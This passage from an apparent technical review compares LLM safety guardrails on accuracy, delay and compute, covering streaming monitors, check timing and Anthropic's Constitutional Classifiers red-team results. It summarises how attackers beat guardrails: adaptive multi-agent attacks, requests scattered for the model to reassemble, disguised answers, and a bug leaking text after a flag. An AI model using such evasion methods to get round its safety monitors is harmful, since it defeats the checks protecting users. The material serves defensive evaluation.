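| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reasoning | 0.857 | 0.895 | 8.59 s |

On harmless prompts, delays ranged from 0.038 seconds for iad-v3 to 8.9 seconds for Mistral Large, another LLM judge, when it reasoned step by step. Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 8.6 seconds when it reasoned about attacks. Used as an input check, either judge could make the antibiotic customer wait about eight seconds or more.

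Some of the results fit the hypothesis. Azure scored at least 0.995 on four of the five collections of legitimate requests but only 0.010 on the fifth, SAGE. Bedrock scored 0.922 on SAGE but 0.112 on a public collection of ready-made ChatGPT prompts. If all those prompts were harmless, it blocked about 94% of them. GPT-4o is a cleaner comparison because only its instructions changed. Moving from simple to detailed instructions raised its score on all five attack collections and slightly lowered it on all five legitimate ones. When it was also told to reason, the delay more than tripled with almost no benefit, and its score fell on four of the five attack collections.

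Other results contradict the hypothesis. Enkrypt AI's hosted guardrail beat the one from Guardrails AI on all ten collections and was about seven times as fast. This comparison needs independent confirmation because Kumar and colleagues work for Enkrypt AI, which sells the winning product and also made iad-v3. But Gemini 2.0 Flash with detailed instructions equalled or beat OpenAI's moderation service on all ten collections, and Enkrypt AI sells neither product. A company that replaced the OpenAI service with Gemini could expect fewer missed attacks and false alarms, but also 0.16 to 0.31 seconds of extra delay.

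The data therefore show a pattern only among the products tested. A guardrail that beats another on every measure is a counterexample to the claim that reducing risk *necessarily* makes something else worse. Catching more harm with the best available guardrail still means giving something up, but this already follows from the ROC curve. The results tables omit lost utility, so that part of the study's claim is untested. The LLMs date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores and delays are a poor guide to current models.

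### Security, efficiency and utility together

Wang and colleagues measured security, efficiency and utility separately, then combined them in a ranking. They first classify guardrails by six properties:

- when the guardrail acts: before, during or after the model writes its answer
- how it decides: by rules, with a classifier or other statistical model, or with an LLM
- how much it considers at once: single words, a whole message or a whole conversation
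- whether it alters the input, for example by scrambling letters to disrupt an attack
- whether it needs access to the main model's internals
- whether it explains its decisions.

They then tested 13 guardrail set-ups, mainly on Llama 3 8B, against nine kinds of attack. GPT-4o rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. Only a 5 counted as a successful attack, so partly harmful answers counted as successful defences. To measure false positives, they used 805 ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval and 1,000 harmless but harmful-looking prompts from OR-Bench. They also recorded the added delay and the extra graphics processor (GPU) memory used.

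The last three columns of the table show relative scores on OR-Bench, from 0 for the worst guardrail tested to 1 for the best. "Output" versions read both the prompt and the answer.

| Guardrail | Attacks that succeeded | Speed | Memory | Few false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7% | – | – | – |
| Prompt Guard (input) | 16.3% | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Llama Guard (output) | 22.5% | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
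| WildGuard (input) | 14.3% | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| WildGuard (output) | 15.8% | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.91 |
| GuardReasoner (input) | 13.5% | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.56 |
| GuardReasoner (output) | 14.1% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.91 |

GuardReasoner was the most secure, but it was among the slowest and used the most memory. Prompt Guard was nearly the fastest and needed almost no memory, but it let through 59.7% of the attacks, many of which Llama 3 then refused. A filter that flags only text with improbable sequences of words raised the fewest false alarms and let through 96% of the attacks.

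WildGuard wrongly flagged more than 10% of the OR-Bench prompts when it read only the prompt and fewer than 5% when it read the answer too. The answer often shows whether an alarming question was innocent, but the guardrail has to wait for the model to generate it.

A guardrail can also reduce security. SmoothLLM, which scrambles characters in the prompt, raised the average success rate of attacks from 23.7% to 30.3%. Most of the increase came from one multi-turn attack, which succeeded 89% of the time with SmoothLLM and 23% without it.

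How much a guardrail helps depends on the model it protects. Attacks on Vicuna 13B, an older model with weaker safety training, succeeded 64.9% of the time without a guardrail and 15.6% of the time when GuardReasoner checked the inputs. The same check prevented a much smaller share of attacks on Llama 3 because Llama 3 already refused most of them.

Wang and colleagues rank the guardrails by the average of five scores, two for security, two for efficiency and one for false alarms. Prompt Guard comes first and GuardReasoner's input version last. The order depends heavily on how the scores are weighted. If a company has memory to spare and drops the memory score, WildGuard's output version moves from fourth to first. The published order is also a poor guide for a pharmacy that worries more about missing an overdose than about renting another GPU.

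### Keeping the accuracy of reasoning without the delay

GuardReasoner's delay comes mostly from the text it generates. In tests reported in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (Sai, Wen and Chen, 2026), its 8-billion-parameter version generated about 289 tokens per query and took 4.4 seconds, while Llama Guard 3 generated fewer than four tokens and took 0.11 seconds.

Shortening a guardrail model's written reasoning can reduce processing time without lowering accuracy. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) used a much larger model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain why each of thousands of examples was harmful or harmless. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B to write such explanations before its verdicts. The original explanations averaged about 300 tokens. Training on one-sentence versions of about 15 tokens gave the same average F1 on standard safety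 tests, 0.841, compared with 0.832 for a model trained without explanations. Full reasoning raised the average time per item by 171%, from 0.019 to about 0.051 seconds, while one-sentence reasoning raised it by 35%. The team measured these times while eight GPUs processed many items together, so they reflect the amount of computation better than the wait for a single user.

Shortening the reasoning somewhat reduced accuracy on unfamiliar policies, such as one that permits slurs in a particular game. On these policies, the model scored 0.878 with full reasoning, 0.854 with one sentence and 0.845 with none. Long reasoning is more useful to a company that often rewrites its rules than to one that keeps a fixed list.

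Sreedhar and colleagues also trained a model with a reasoning switch. A marker at the start of each training example indicated whether the model should explain itself or answer directly, with half of the examples in each mode. On standard tests it scored 0.847 when it answered directly and 0.846 when it reasoned. Learning to give reasons had evidently made its direct answers more accurate, and these are as fast as those of an ordinary guard model, though the company has to pay for the extra training. On unfamiliar policies, reasoning still helped, with a score of 0.868 against 0.855. An operator could therefore leave reasoning off for routine checks and turn it on when the policy changes.

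CoLaGuard, the guard model that Sai and colleagues built, still reasons before every verdict, but it uses its hidden state instead of words. The hidden state is the list of numbers that the model computes at each position in a text and uses to predict the next token.

1. The developers train Llama 3.1 8B on 127,000 examples to write its reasons step by step and then give a verdict. At this point it works like GuardReasoner.
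2. They delete the first written step from the examples and put an internal step in its place. At an internal step the model writes nothing, and its last hidden state becomes part of its next input.
3. They train the model again on the remaining text and the verdict. No example specifies what the internal step should contain, so training adjusts it only according to whether it helps the model produce what follows.
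4. They repeat this until six internal steps have replaced six written ones. About 80% of the examples have no more than six steps, and a last round of training removes any text left over from longer ones.
5. In use, the guard reads the prompt and the answer, performs the six internal steps and writes only its verdicts.

Feeding a hidden state straight back causes difficulties, because the model learned to read numbers that represent words. CoLaGuard therefore mixes the two:

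mixed input = 0.6 × hidden state + 0.4 × predicted word.

The "predicted word" is an average of the representations of the most likely next tokens, weighted by their probability. A small additional network then converts this average into a form closer to ordinary input. A version that fed back the raw hidden state had a combined F1 score of 81.8 out of 100, and feeding back the average instead raised it to 83.8.

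GuardReasoner also scored 83.8. CoLaGuard cut the time per query from 4,408 to 342 ms, a 12.9-fold speedup, and used 22.4 times fewer tokens. It still took about three times as long as Llama Guard 3, which scored 75.6.

Most of CoLaGuard's advantage over Llama Guard 3 came from its training. When Sai and colleagues skipped all six internal steps, the model still scored 80.9 and took 236 ms. The steps added 2.9 points and about 106 ms. This agrees with the reasoning switch result, where a model trained on written reasons did better even when it wrote none.

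The claim of matching accuracy needs two qualifications. The comparison used a version of GuardReasoner without its final round of training on difficult examples. It also relied on averages over many benchmarks, and CoLaGuard did worse on attacks. *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested both on 3,095 adversarial prompts, where CoLaGuard 8B scored 88.2 and the smaller GuardReasoner 3B scored 94.0. RealGuard competes with both models, so its developers had no obvious reason to favour GuardReasoner. They also confirmed the speedup. On their equipment, with inputs processed eight at a time, CoLaGuard took 59 ms per input and GuardReasoner 8B took 792 ms, a 13.5-fold difference. The ratio was nearly the same in both laboratories, although the delays differed by a factor of more than five.

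The same tests suggest that a guardrail may not need to reason before giving its verdict. Qwen3Guard 4B, which gives its verdict directly, averaged 84.5 across three moderation tasks in 54 ms, compared with 84.0 for GuardReasoner 8B. That score used Qwen3Guard's "loose" setting, which treats borderline text as harmless. On the strict setting it averaged 82.9, so part of its advantage came from the choice of threshold.

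Internal reasoning also leaves nothing for a reviewer to read. RealGuard includes a separate small model that writes explanations on request. Writing one takes about a quarter of a second and doesn't delay routine verdicts. Another LLM judged up to 88% of these explanations acceptable. However, Liu and colleagues report a case in which a fluent explanation supported a wrong decision, so a reviewer can't treat an explanation as proof of how the guard decided.

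### What fixed test sets miss

Most of these benchmarks use attacks written before the test, whereas a real attacker can see that a message has failed and try another. Wang and colleagues tested both fixed and adaptive attacks. ActorAttack, a fixed set of multi-message attacks, succeeded 10.7% of the time against GuardReasoner's output version. X-Teaming, in which several AI agents plan an attack and revise it as it unfolds, succeeded 95% of the time against the same guardrail and 91% with no guardrail, so GuardReasoner gave no measurable protection against it. The two attacks differ in more than their ability to adapt, but a low success rate for the fixed one is clearly weak evidence of security against the adaptive one. Sai and colleagues did not test CoLaGuard against adaptive attackers, which would require people or programs that can keep probing the guard.

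Guardrails can also do well on public prompts because their training data included similar ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared results on 1,300 public prompts with results on 145 new ones. Even Granite Guardian 3.2 5B, the guard with the smallest drop, scored 6.5 percentage points lower on the new prompts. The new prompts may simply have been harder, because they hid their purpose behind an innocent-looking context while the public ones were openly harmful. *GuardNet* (2026) reports a classifier with an F1 of 1.000 on a test that overlapped with public data and 0.000 on another. But the classifier is meant to detect prompt injection, and the second test consists largely of plain requests, so the zero may reflect the change of task more than memorisation.

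False-alarm rates measured on benchmarks can also be much higher than those in ordinary use. OR-Bench and PHTest contain harmless prompts chosen to look dangerous, which customers seldom send. One version of SelfDefend, a guardrail that uses an LLM, wrongly flagged 22.1% of OR-Bench prompts but no more than 8.3% of the ordinary instructions in AlpacaEval.

Small test sets also leave false positive rates uncertain. *COGNIT-Guard* wrongly flagged one of 238 harmless prompts, or 0.42%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.01% to 2.3%. To show with similar confidence that a guardrail's false positive rate is below 0.05%, a tester would need about 6,000 harmless prompts with no false alarms. The same test contained 369 violations, which made up 61% of its prompts. Of the prompts the guard flagged, 99.7% were violations. If only one prompt in 10,000 were a violation, the same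 error rates would reduce that share to about 2%.

The share of harmful prompts can change which guardrail looks best. Hu compares models by the cost formula described earlier, where a wrong block counts as 1 and a lower score is better. If half of the items are harmful and a miss is as bad as a wrong block, Qwen2.5 32B scores 0.14 per item and OLMo 0.32. If 5% are harmful, OLMo does better, at 0.12 against 0.18, because it flags so little. If one in 10,000 is harmful but a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a wrong block, Qwen does better again, at 0.27 against 0.64. None of these benchmarks measured how much real traffic is harmful, so a company has to estimate that share from its own logs before choosing between the two.

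## Experiments on checking before, during or after the answer

After choosing a guardrail, a company has to decide when to run it. The same check can delay the first words of the answer noticeably or not at all, depending on what the rest of the system does while the check runs.

### Four times to run a check

Suppose the pharmacy's model takes 0.6 seconds to produce its first token and then writes 100 tokens a second, so it finishes a 600-token answer in about 6.6 seconds. An input check takes 0.2 seconds. The first two options in the table check the customer's message and the last two check the model's answer, so a product can use one of each.

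| When the check runs | First words appear after | What the user can see before a flag | Model's work wasted on a flagged request |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the message, before the model starts | 0.8 s | Nothing | None |
| On the message, while the model starts | 0.6 s | Nothing | Up to 0.2 s |
| On each 200 tokens, before display | 2.6 s, plus the check | Earlier chunks that passed | Everything written so far |
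| On the answer, after display | 0.6 s | Up to the whole answer | Up to the whole answer |

Running the input check in parallel with the model makes the wait the longer of the two times instead of their sum:

in series: 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 seconds

in parallel: max(0.2, 0.6) = 0.6 seconds.

The system still has to hold back the first words until the check finishes. A check that took a full second would make the customer wait 1.0 seconds if it ran alongside the model and 1.6 seconds if it ran first. The parallel design gives the customer a faster answer with the same protection, but it wastes a little computing because the model starts work on requests that the check then blocks. If the check flags one request in 100, the waste averages 0.002 seconds of the model's time per request, or about 0.03% of the time a full answer takes. The waste would be larger if an attacker flooded the service with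 messages that the check will flag, since each one now uses some of the main model's time.

Holding back the first 200 tokens adds two seconds because the model writes 100 tokens a second. Later chunks add no noticeable wait because each arrives well before the customer has finished reading the previous one. The end of the answer is delayed only by the duration of the last check. This design can still let through harmful content that is spread across chunks if each part looks harmless when it is checked.

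Showing the answer at once and withdrawing it after a flag is as fast as having no check. If the check waits for the complete answer, the text is on screen for about six seconds before it is withdrawn. An ordinary reader reads only a small part of it in that time, but an attacker can copy it or record the screen. Withdrawal therefore gives the distressed man some protection, unless the fatal dose is in the first sentence, but does very little for security.

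A tool call can't be withdrawn even in this limited way, because it takes effect when the other software receives it. If the model emails a customer's medication list to the wrong address, flagging the email a second later doesn't bring it back. A pharmacist might cancel a wrong refill order, but only after noticing it. Even a web search can reveal a customer's medications to the search engine company. The system should therefore finish its checks before it executes any call. This usually adds less delay than holding back text. The pharmacy's software can't act on half an order, so the system has to wait for the complete call anyway, and the check adds only its own running time.

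### Detecting harm in an unfinished answer

Checking during the answer, which researchers call partial detection, requires a guard that can classify incomplete answers. Ordinary guards do this badly. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter classifier on complete answers. It wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless answers when it was run on the whole text and 36.8% when it was run after each new token.

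Li and colleagues then built a streaming content monitor that learns from labels on individual words. They made the labels for their dataset, FineHarm, which has about 29,000 prompts with answers, in three steps:

1. An LLM splits each answer into sentences and labels each sentence harmful or harmless.
2. The team discards answers whose sentence labels contradict the label of the whole answer.
3. Software marks the nouns, verbs and adjectives in each harmful sentence as harmful, and every other word as harmless.

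The third step is crude. For example, it marks "email" as harmful in a sentence about breaking into someone's account. But a monitor trained on these labels did better than one trained on labels from GPT-4o-mini, which had picked out the words to delete so that an answer would be harmless.

During training, the monitor also predicts whether the whole answer is harmful, and a penalty discourages word scores that contradict this prediction. In use, it stops the model once it has flagged a set number of tokens (four in the main tests). Raising that number increased precision from about 84% to 98% but reduced the share of harmful answers caught from about 99% to 91%.

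The monitor's widely quoted score of over 95% is the average of its F1 scores for harmful and harmless answers, not an accuracy rate. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 97.5%, missing 2.8% of harmful answers and wrongly flagging 2.3% of harmless ones. On average, it flagged an answer after 18% of the text. Harmful answers in FineHarm average about 416 words, so a product that displayed text immediately would typically show about 75 words before stopping.

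These results came from test data made the same way as the training data. *PGuard* (2026), which describes a competing monitor from Alibaba, retested the 7-billion-parameter version on eight datasets. That version scored 0.973 on FineHarm but averaged only 0.782 across all eight.

### Harm that appears late

We can learn little from an average of 18% about answers that start well and turn harmful near the end. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) gives the example of a harmless question about pesticide toxicity whose answer, after several paragraphs, turns into instructions for making the poison. If the harm starts 90% of the way through, an alarm at 18% can only be a guess. Li and colleagues acknowledge that in the worst case their monitor raises the alarm only at the end, when a product that shows text immediately has already shown the whole answer.

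*Predict, Don't React* (2026) uses a more informative measure than the percentage read. An alarm counts as on time if it comes by the end of the passage where harm begins, and as late if it comes afterwards. A guard that flagged every answer at the first word would always be on time, so this measure is useful only alongside a false positive rate.

A guard can learn this mistake from its training data. In the first set of answers Lenin and colleagues assembled, only 2.2% of the harmful ones contained any safe text before the harm. A guard can score well on such data by judging the question and ignoring the answer. To test for this, the team gave their guard pairs of answers to the same question, one safe and one harmful. It handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly. In the pharmacy, a guard like this might cut off a careful reply to the toddler's parent because the question mentions a dangerous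 dose.

Lenin and colleagues trained the guard further on 106,043 new answers, including many that turned harmful partway through, and then averaged the old and new versions of the guard. Its F1 score across six benchmarks rose from 72.8 to 83.6, and false positives fell by 38%. The improvement came from better training, so it doesn't make users wait longer. With 64 answers running at once on one GPU, the guard takes 0.37 ms per token for each answer, while the model in the example takes 10 ms to write a token.

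*Kelp* (2025) seems to contradict the finding that harm usually starts immediately. Only 1.25% of its samples had their first harmful word among the first ten tokens. The results may differ partly because the papers define the start of harm differently. Lenin and colleagues count from the start of the passage that makes the answer unsafe, while *Kelp* used an LLM to find the first harmful word, which may come later in the same sentence. A harmful word at position 15 would also fall outside the first ten tokens but still be very early. Neither figure measures how often harm appears late in real use.

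Early alarms are ambiguous for the same reason. *PGuard* reports that 86.3% of the harmful answers its monitor caught were flagged within the first 10% of the text. Some of those answers may have been harmful from the start, and in others the monitor may have reacted to the question. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) introduces a benchmark that distinguishes these cases by testing whether a guard raises no alarm during a harmless opening and flags harm soon after it begins.

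### The price of stopping early

A guard that checks an answer repeatedly has more chances to raise a false alarm. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SentGuard* on answers that included the model's written reasoning. WildGuard, a guard model described earlier, had an F1 score of 95.4 out of 100 when it read complete answers. When it checked the same kind of answers after every sentence, it flagged 45% of the harmless ones at least once.

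A guard that checks a sensitive passage before it is complete may block harmless text or miss a jailbreak. *FreoStream* (2026) attributes these errors to the guard not seeing the text that follows.

Training a guard on partial answers helps it catch harmful answers sooner. Yu and colleagues trained their guard, SentGuard, on answers cut off at different sentences, with extra examples from around the point where harm begins. On one benchmark, this training raised the share of harmful answers caught within two sentences from 61% to 89%. Across five benchmarks, SentGuard caught 90.5% of harmful answers within two sentences and interrupted 7.4% of harmless ones, though it interrupted 15.2% of harmless answers on one of the five.

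The threshold still affects how often a guard stops harmless answers. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a guard that stopped 95% of harmful answers before they finished, usually after about 7% of the text. At that threshold it also interrupted 28.5% of harmless answers, which would make a pharmacy assistant nearly useless. As with other benchmarks, the rate of false alarms should be lower in ordinary use, but it may not be negligible. Versions of the *PGuard* monitor stopped about 4% to 5% of answers from everyday ChatGPT conversations that the team treated as harmless.

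SentGuard also shows that a product can check text before display without a two-second wait. It holds back one sentence at a time and checks it while the model writes the next. Yu and colleagues estimated the delay by replaying answers that averaged 160 tokens in 16 chunks, with each check taking 36 ms. Pausing the model for every check added 576 ms. Checking while the model kept writing added 36 ms at speeds of up to 160 tokens a second, the same as a single check at the end. At 320 tokens a second, the checks fell slightly behind the model and the delay rose to 102.5 ms.

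In the pharmacy example, the long wait came from the size of the chunk, not from the check. Holding back ten tokens instead of 200 would show the first words after about 0.74 seconds instead of 2.6. The guard can still have enough context with small chunks, since SentGuard rereads everything written so far at each check. However, the company would need to run 16 checks instead of one.

Stopping harmful answers early offsets little of the extra computing that checking requires. On the benchmark with the largest savings, SentGuard saved an average of 451 tokens per harmful answer. If one answer in 10,000 were harmful, the average saving would be less than 0.05 tokens per request. Activation probes avoid most of the extra computing. In its developers' tests, the PGuard probe increased the time to first token by at most 3.6%, or about 0.02 seconds in this example.

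### Streaming modes in deployed products

Commercial guardrails can either hold text back until it is checked or check it after display, but their defaults differ. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*, in the documentation for its NeMo Guardrails toolkit, gives a default chunk size of 200 tokens. The toolkit carries 50 tokens over from one chunk to the next for context, so a check may not include a disclaimer 300 tokens earlier. When a developer turns on streaming with output checks, the toolkit by default sends text to the user before checking it. At 100 tokens a second, about two seconds of text can appear before the check on it begins. Changing one setting makes the toolkit check first, but the user then waits about two seconds for each chunk unless the developer also reduces the chunk size.

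By default, Amazon's Bedrock service holds back one or more chunks of a streamed response until the scan is complete, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*. AWS says this "introduces some latency" but is more accurate than the asynchronous alternative.

Microsoft's Azure service also holds text back by default, but customers can choose an asynchronous filter that sends text immediately and checks it in the background. Microsoft (2023) initially limited this option to approved customers and warned that users might receive harmful passages that the default mode would have filtered. Any customer can now turn it on. The filter can flag harmful text up to about 1,000 characters late. At roughly four characters per token, that is 250 tokens, or 2.5 seconds of text in the pharmacy example.

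Some developers choose this mode just because the default looks slow. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a troubleshooting page for a toolkit for building AI applications, addresses complaints that text from Azure arrives slowly and in big chunks. The fix it gives, which came from users, is to switch to the asynchronous filter. The text then appears sooner, but the filter no longer checks it before it is displayed.

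### Whether people notice the delay

According to long-standing design guidelines, a response within 0.1 seconds feels instant, one within a second doesn't interrupt the user's train of thought, and attention drifts after about ten seconds. By that standard, an input check that lengthens the wait from 0.6 to 0.8 seconds should bother few people, but holding back 200 tokens pushes the wait past one second.

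Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, tested longer waits on 240 people in the United States. Each person used GPT-4o for writing or advice tasks, with a wait of 2, 9 or 20 seconds before the first token. At 2 seconds, 24% to 29% said they had noticed a delay, depending on the task, compared with 61% to 73% at 9 seconds.

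The longer waits did not reduce satisfaction. People rated the answers less thoughtful after 2 seconds than after 9 (5.76 against 6.09 on a seven-point scale) and slightly less useful. Trust did not differ detectably. Many of those who noticed a delay took it as a sign that the AI was thinking. The experiment had no wait shorter than 2 seconds, so it can't show whether people notice an extra 0.2 seconds. The participants were paid to finish their tasks, so they had a reason to put up with delays that might drive a customer away.

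Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, studied people who were free to leave, using 324,029 conversations from compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. When congestion slowed the first exchange, visitors were 1.3 percentage points less likely to ask a second question for each doubling of the wait. Most of the drop came from the slowest fifth of waits. They found the same tendency in about 4.4 million ChatGPT replies. If the relationship held for small changes, adding 0.2 seconds to a 6.6-second answer would reduce the chance of a second question by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

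The way text appeared made a much bigger difference. When a visitor repeated an earlier prompt, compar:IA randomly either streamed a new answer or showed a stored one from the same model all at once. Chen and colleagues found 265 texts that had appeared both ways. These texts won 57% of their decisive votes when streamed and 29% when shown all at once. Visitors also called them superficial or incorrect more often when they were shown all at once.

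This is a reason not to hold a complete answer and then display it all at once. The evidence is indirect because the stored answers appeared almost immediately, whereas a held answer would appear after several seconds. A company can avoid the problem by releasing text gradually after it passes the check.

Delays matter more in speech. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) reports an experiment in which 54 people talked to virtual characters. Longer delays made the characters seem less competent and made people less willing to talk to them again. Most participants preferred the characters that replied after 1.5 seconds, and most disliked those that took 6.5 seconds. Holding an answer for two seconds is therefore a bigger risk for a pharmacy's telephone assistant than for its typed chat.

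## Red-team tests of Constitutional Classifiers and their running cost

Companies test guardrails against attackers who adapt by red-teaming, which means inviting people to attack a system and report what works. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published red-team results, refusal rates and compute use for successive versions of a guardrail called Constitutional Classifiers. This is the fullest published case of all three being measured together. The classifiers cover only help with making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

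### The 2025 system

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, started from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about what the model may and may not discuss. For example, the rules allow a list of common medicines and their uses, and forbid advice on producing chemical weapons. The team turned the rules into classifiers in three steps:

1. A model with no training to refuse wrote requests and answers for every category, permitted and forbidden.
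2. Other programs translated and paraphrased these examples and rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. The team trained one classifier to screen requests and another to screen answers.

The output classifier scores the answer after every token and stops it once the score passes the threshold, so the product can still stream answers. When the rules change, the company can generate new training examples instead of collecting them by hand.

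Listing the permitted topics improved both security and answer quality. Training on harmless examples generated from that list improved attack detection by more than 40%, probably because a classifier with fewer false alarms can run at a lower threshold.

Anthropic's announcement *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a test of 10,000 computer-generated attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The classifiers reduced the attacks' success rate from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, the refusal rate was 0.38 percentage points higher with the classifiers, a difference of about 19 conversations that was not statistically significant.

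Sharma and colleagues estimated that the classifiers added 23.7% to compute. They based this on the company's prices and a sample of 1,000 exchanges, which averaged 19,323 tokens of input and 607 tokens of output, so about 97% of the text the classifiers read was input. The overhead would probably be lower for a product with short questions and long answers, because the main model uses more compute to write a token than to read one.

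The average refusal rate understates how often chemistry questions were refused. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder science test. Claude itself refused 3.6% of ordinary users' chemistry questions, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. Larger classifiers made fewer of these errors at the same level of robustness, so a company could reduce the errors by spending more on computing.

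Some alarms also came too late. When the team cut each blocked answer at the point of the alarm, 117 of the 10,000 attacks had already produced harmful text. The 4.4% figure excludes these cases because the team calculated it on complete answers.

Anthropic also paid people to attack an earlier prototype of the guarded Claude. About 183 people spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it, and nobody got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions with a single technique. However, the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which would make a product almost unusable. The 0.38-point rise in refusals comes from a later system, not the one attacked in those 4,720 hours.

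An accurate classifier gives little protection if the surrounding software acts on its decision too late. One reported jailbreak seemed to succeed only because a software error sent users up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged the response.

In February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack an improved version for a week. By Anthropic's count, 339 people passed at least the first of eight questions, and together they spent about 3,700 hours trying. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four participants did after that, one of them with a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on most or all questions in a subject. The test was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas an operator could normally fix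 a weakness after noticing it.

### Reading the answer together with the prompt

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two general ways attackers beat this design. Some scattered a forbidden request through harmless-looking text and had the model reassemble it. Others had the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to a reader who hadn't seen the prompt. Each classifier checked only one side of the conversation, and neither looked dangerous enough on its own to be flagged.

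These attacks also make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of hard science questions correctly when asked normally, but only 32.3% under one such attack and 49% under another. The difference between the two attacks suggests that a better attack could preserve more of the model's ability.

The team replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the user's message and then checks the answer against it in batches as the model writes. The team set both systems' thresholds to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chats, so neither could look more secure just by refusing more. Red-teamers found serious weaknesses about half as often per attempt in the new system. Refusals of real traffic also fell by about half, from 0.073% to 0.038%. But the safeguards needed 50% more computing than the previous pair, because a larger model now read the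 answers.

### The arithmetic of a cascade

To reduce the cost, Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade of two exchange classifiers. If the first check costs c₁ per request, the second costs c₂, and the first passes on a share e of the traffic, then

average cost = c₁ + e × c₂.

The first classifier cost about a third as much as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. If the second costs 1 unit,

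average cost = 1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units,

and the first stage accounts for 0.33/0.43, or 77%, of the total.

Running the second classifier on everything would cost 1 unit, so the cascade should cut the cost by a factor of about 2.3. The complete system cost 5.4 times less than the earlier exchange classifier, but a factor of 3 came from a newer, more efficient second-stage model. That leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the cascade, which is somewhat below the estimated 2.3 and smaller than the saving from the newer model.

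When the first stage flags something harmless, the result is extra computation rather than a refusal, so the team could set the threshold low enough to catch the vast majority of the attacks it knew about. However, an attack that the first stage misses never reaches the second, which is the weakness described in the theory of low-compute filters.

Escalating less saves little because most of the running cost is in the first stage. Halving the escalated share to 5% would only reduce the average cost from 0.43 to 0.38 units. If the first stage cost nothing, the average would drop to 0.10 units even with 10% escalated.

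### Activation probes

An activation probe can make the first stage almost free. A language model processes each token through a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. The probe joins the lists from all the layers into one long list, ψ_t, for the token at position t. It multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and adds a constant b:

z_t = w · ψ_t + b.

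A standard function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns this score into a probability of harm between 0 and 1.

A single odd word could produce a high score and stop a harmless answer. In training, the team therefore averaged each score with those of the 15 tokens before it:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−15)) / 16.

The deployed probe uses a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens. This has a similar effect, and the system needs to store only one number between tokens.

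Training also has to deal with exchanges that begin harmlessly. Each training example has one label, y, for the whole exchange, which is 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it isn't. If the probe correctly gives a low score to the innocent opening of a harmful exchange, ordinary training treats that as a mistake. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the positions unequally:

loss = sum over t of v_t × ℓ(y, σ(z̄_t)),

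v_t = e^(z̄_t/τ) / (sum over all positions s of e^(z̄_s/τ)).

Here ℓ is cross-entropy, the usual penalty for a wrong prediction, and v_t is the weight of position t. The constant τ, which the team set to 1, controls how much more weight high scores get.

Suppose a harmful exchange has three positions, only the last of which is dangerous, and their scores are −4, −4 and 3. With equal weights, the average penalty is about 2.7, and nearly all of it comes from the two low scores, even though they are correct. With the new weights, the last position gets 99.8% of the weight and the penalty falls to about 0.06. In a harmless exchange, the same rule gives most of the weight to the highest score, so training penalises a confident false alarm heavily. This suits streaming, where one false alarm ends the answer. Smoothing and weighting each reduced the number of successful attacks, and using both worked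 best.

For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer, the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token (2 × 46 × 4,096). A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. Probes can also be faster. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026), separate guard models took 50 to 90 ms per prompt on a consumer graphics card, while a probe that shared the main model's computation added about 4 ms.

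Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that simple probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model. The improved training narrowed the gap between probes and larger classifiers. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the new probe let through about 1.4% of attacks. The cascade's first-stage classifier let through more, and the second-stage classifier, which the team had trained from the much larger Claude Haiku 4.5, let through slightly fewer. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

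A probe and a separate classifier tend to make different mistakes, so averaging their scores stopped more attacks than using either alone. Averaging the scores of two separate classifiers helped less. The team chose the best weights for each pair using the same data it tested them on, which makes the combinations look slightly better than they are. However, equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier.

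### Four systems compared

In the final system, a probe watches every exchange and escalates suspicious ones to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier.

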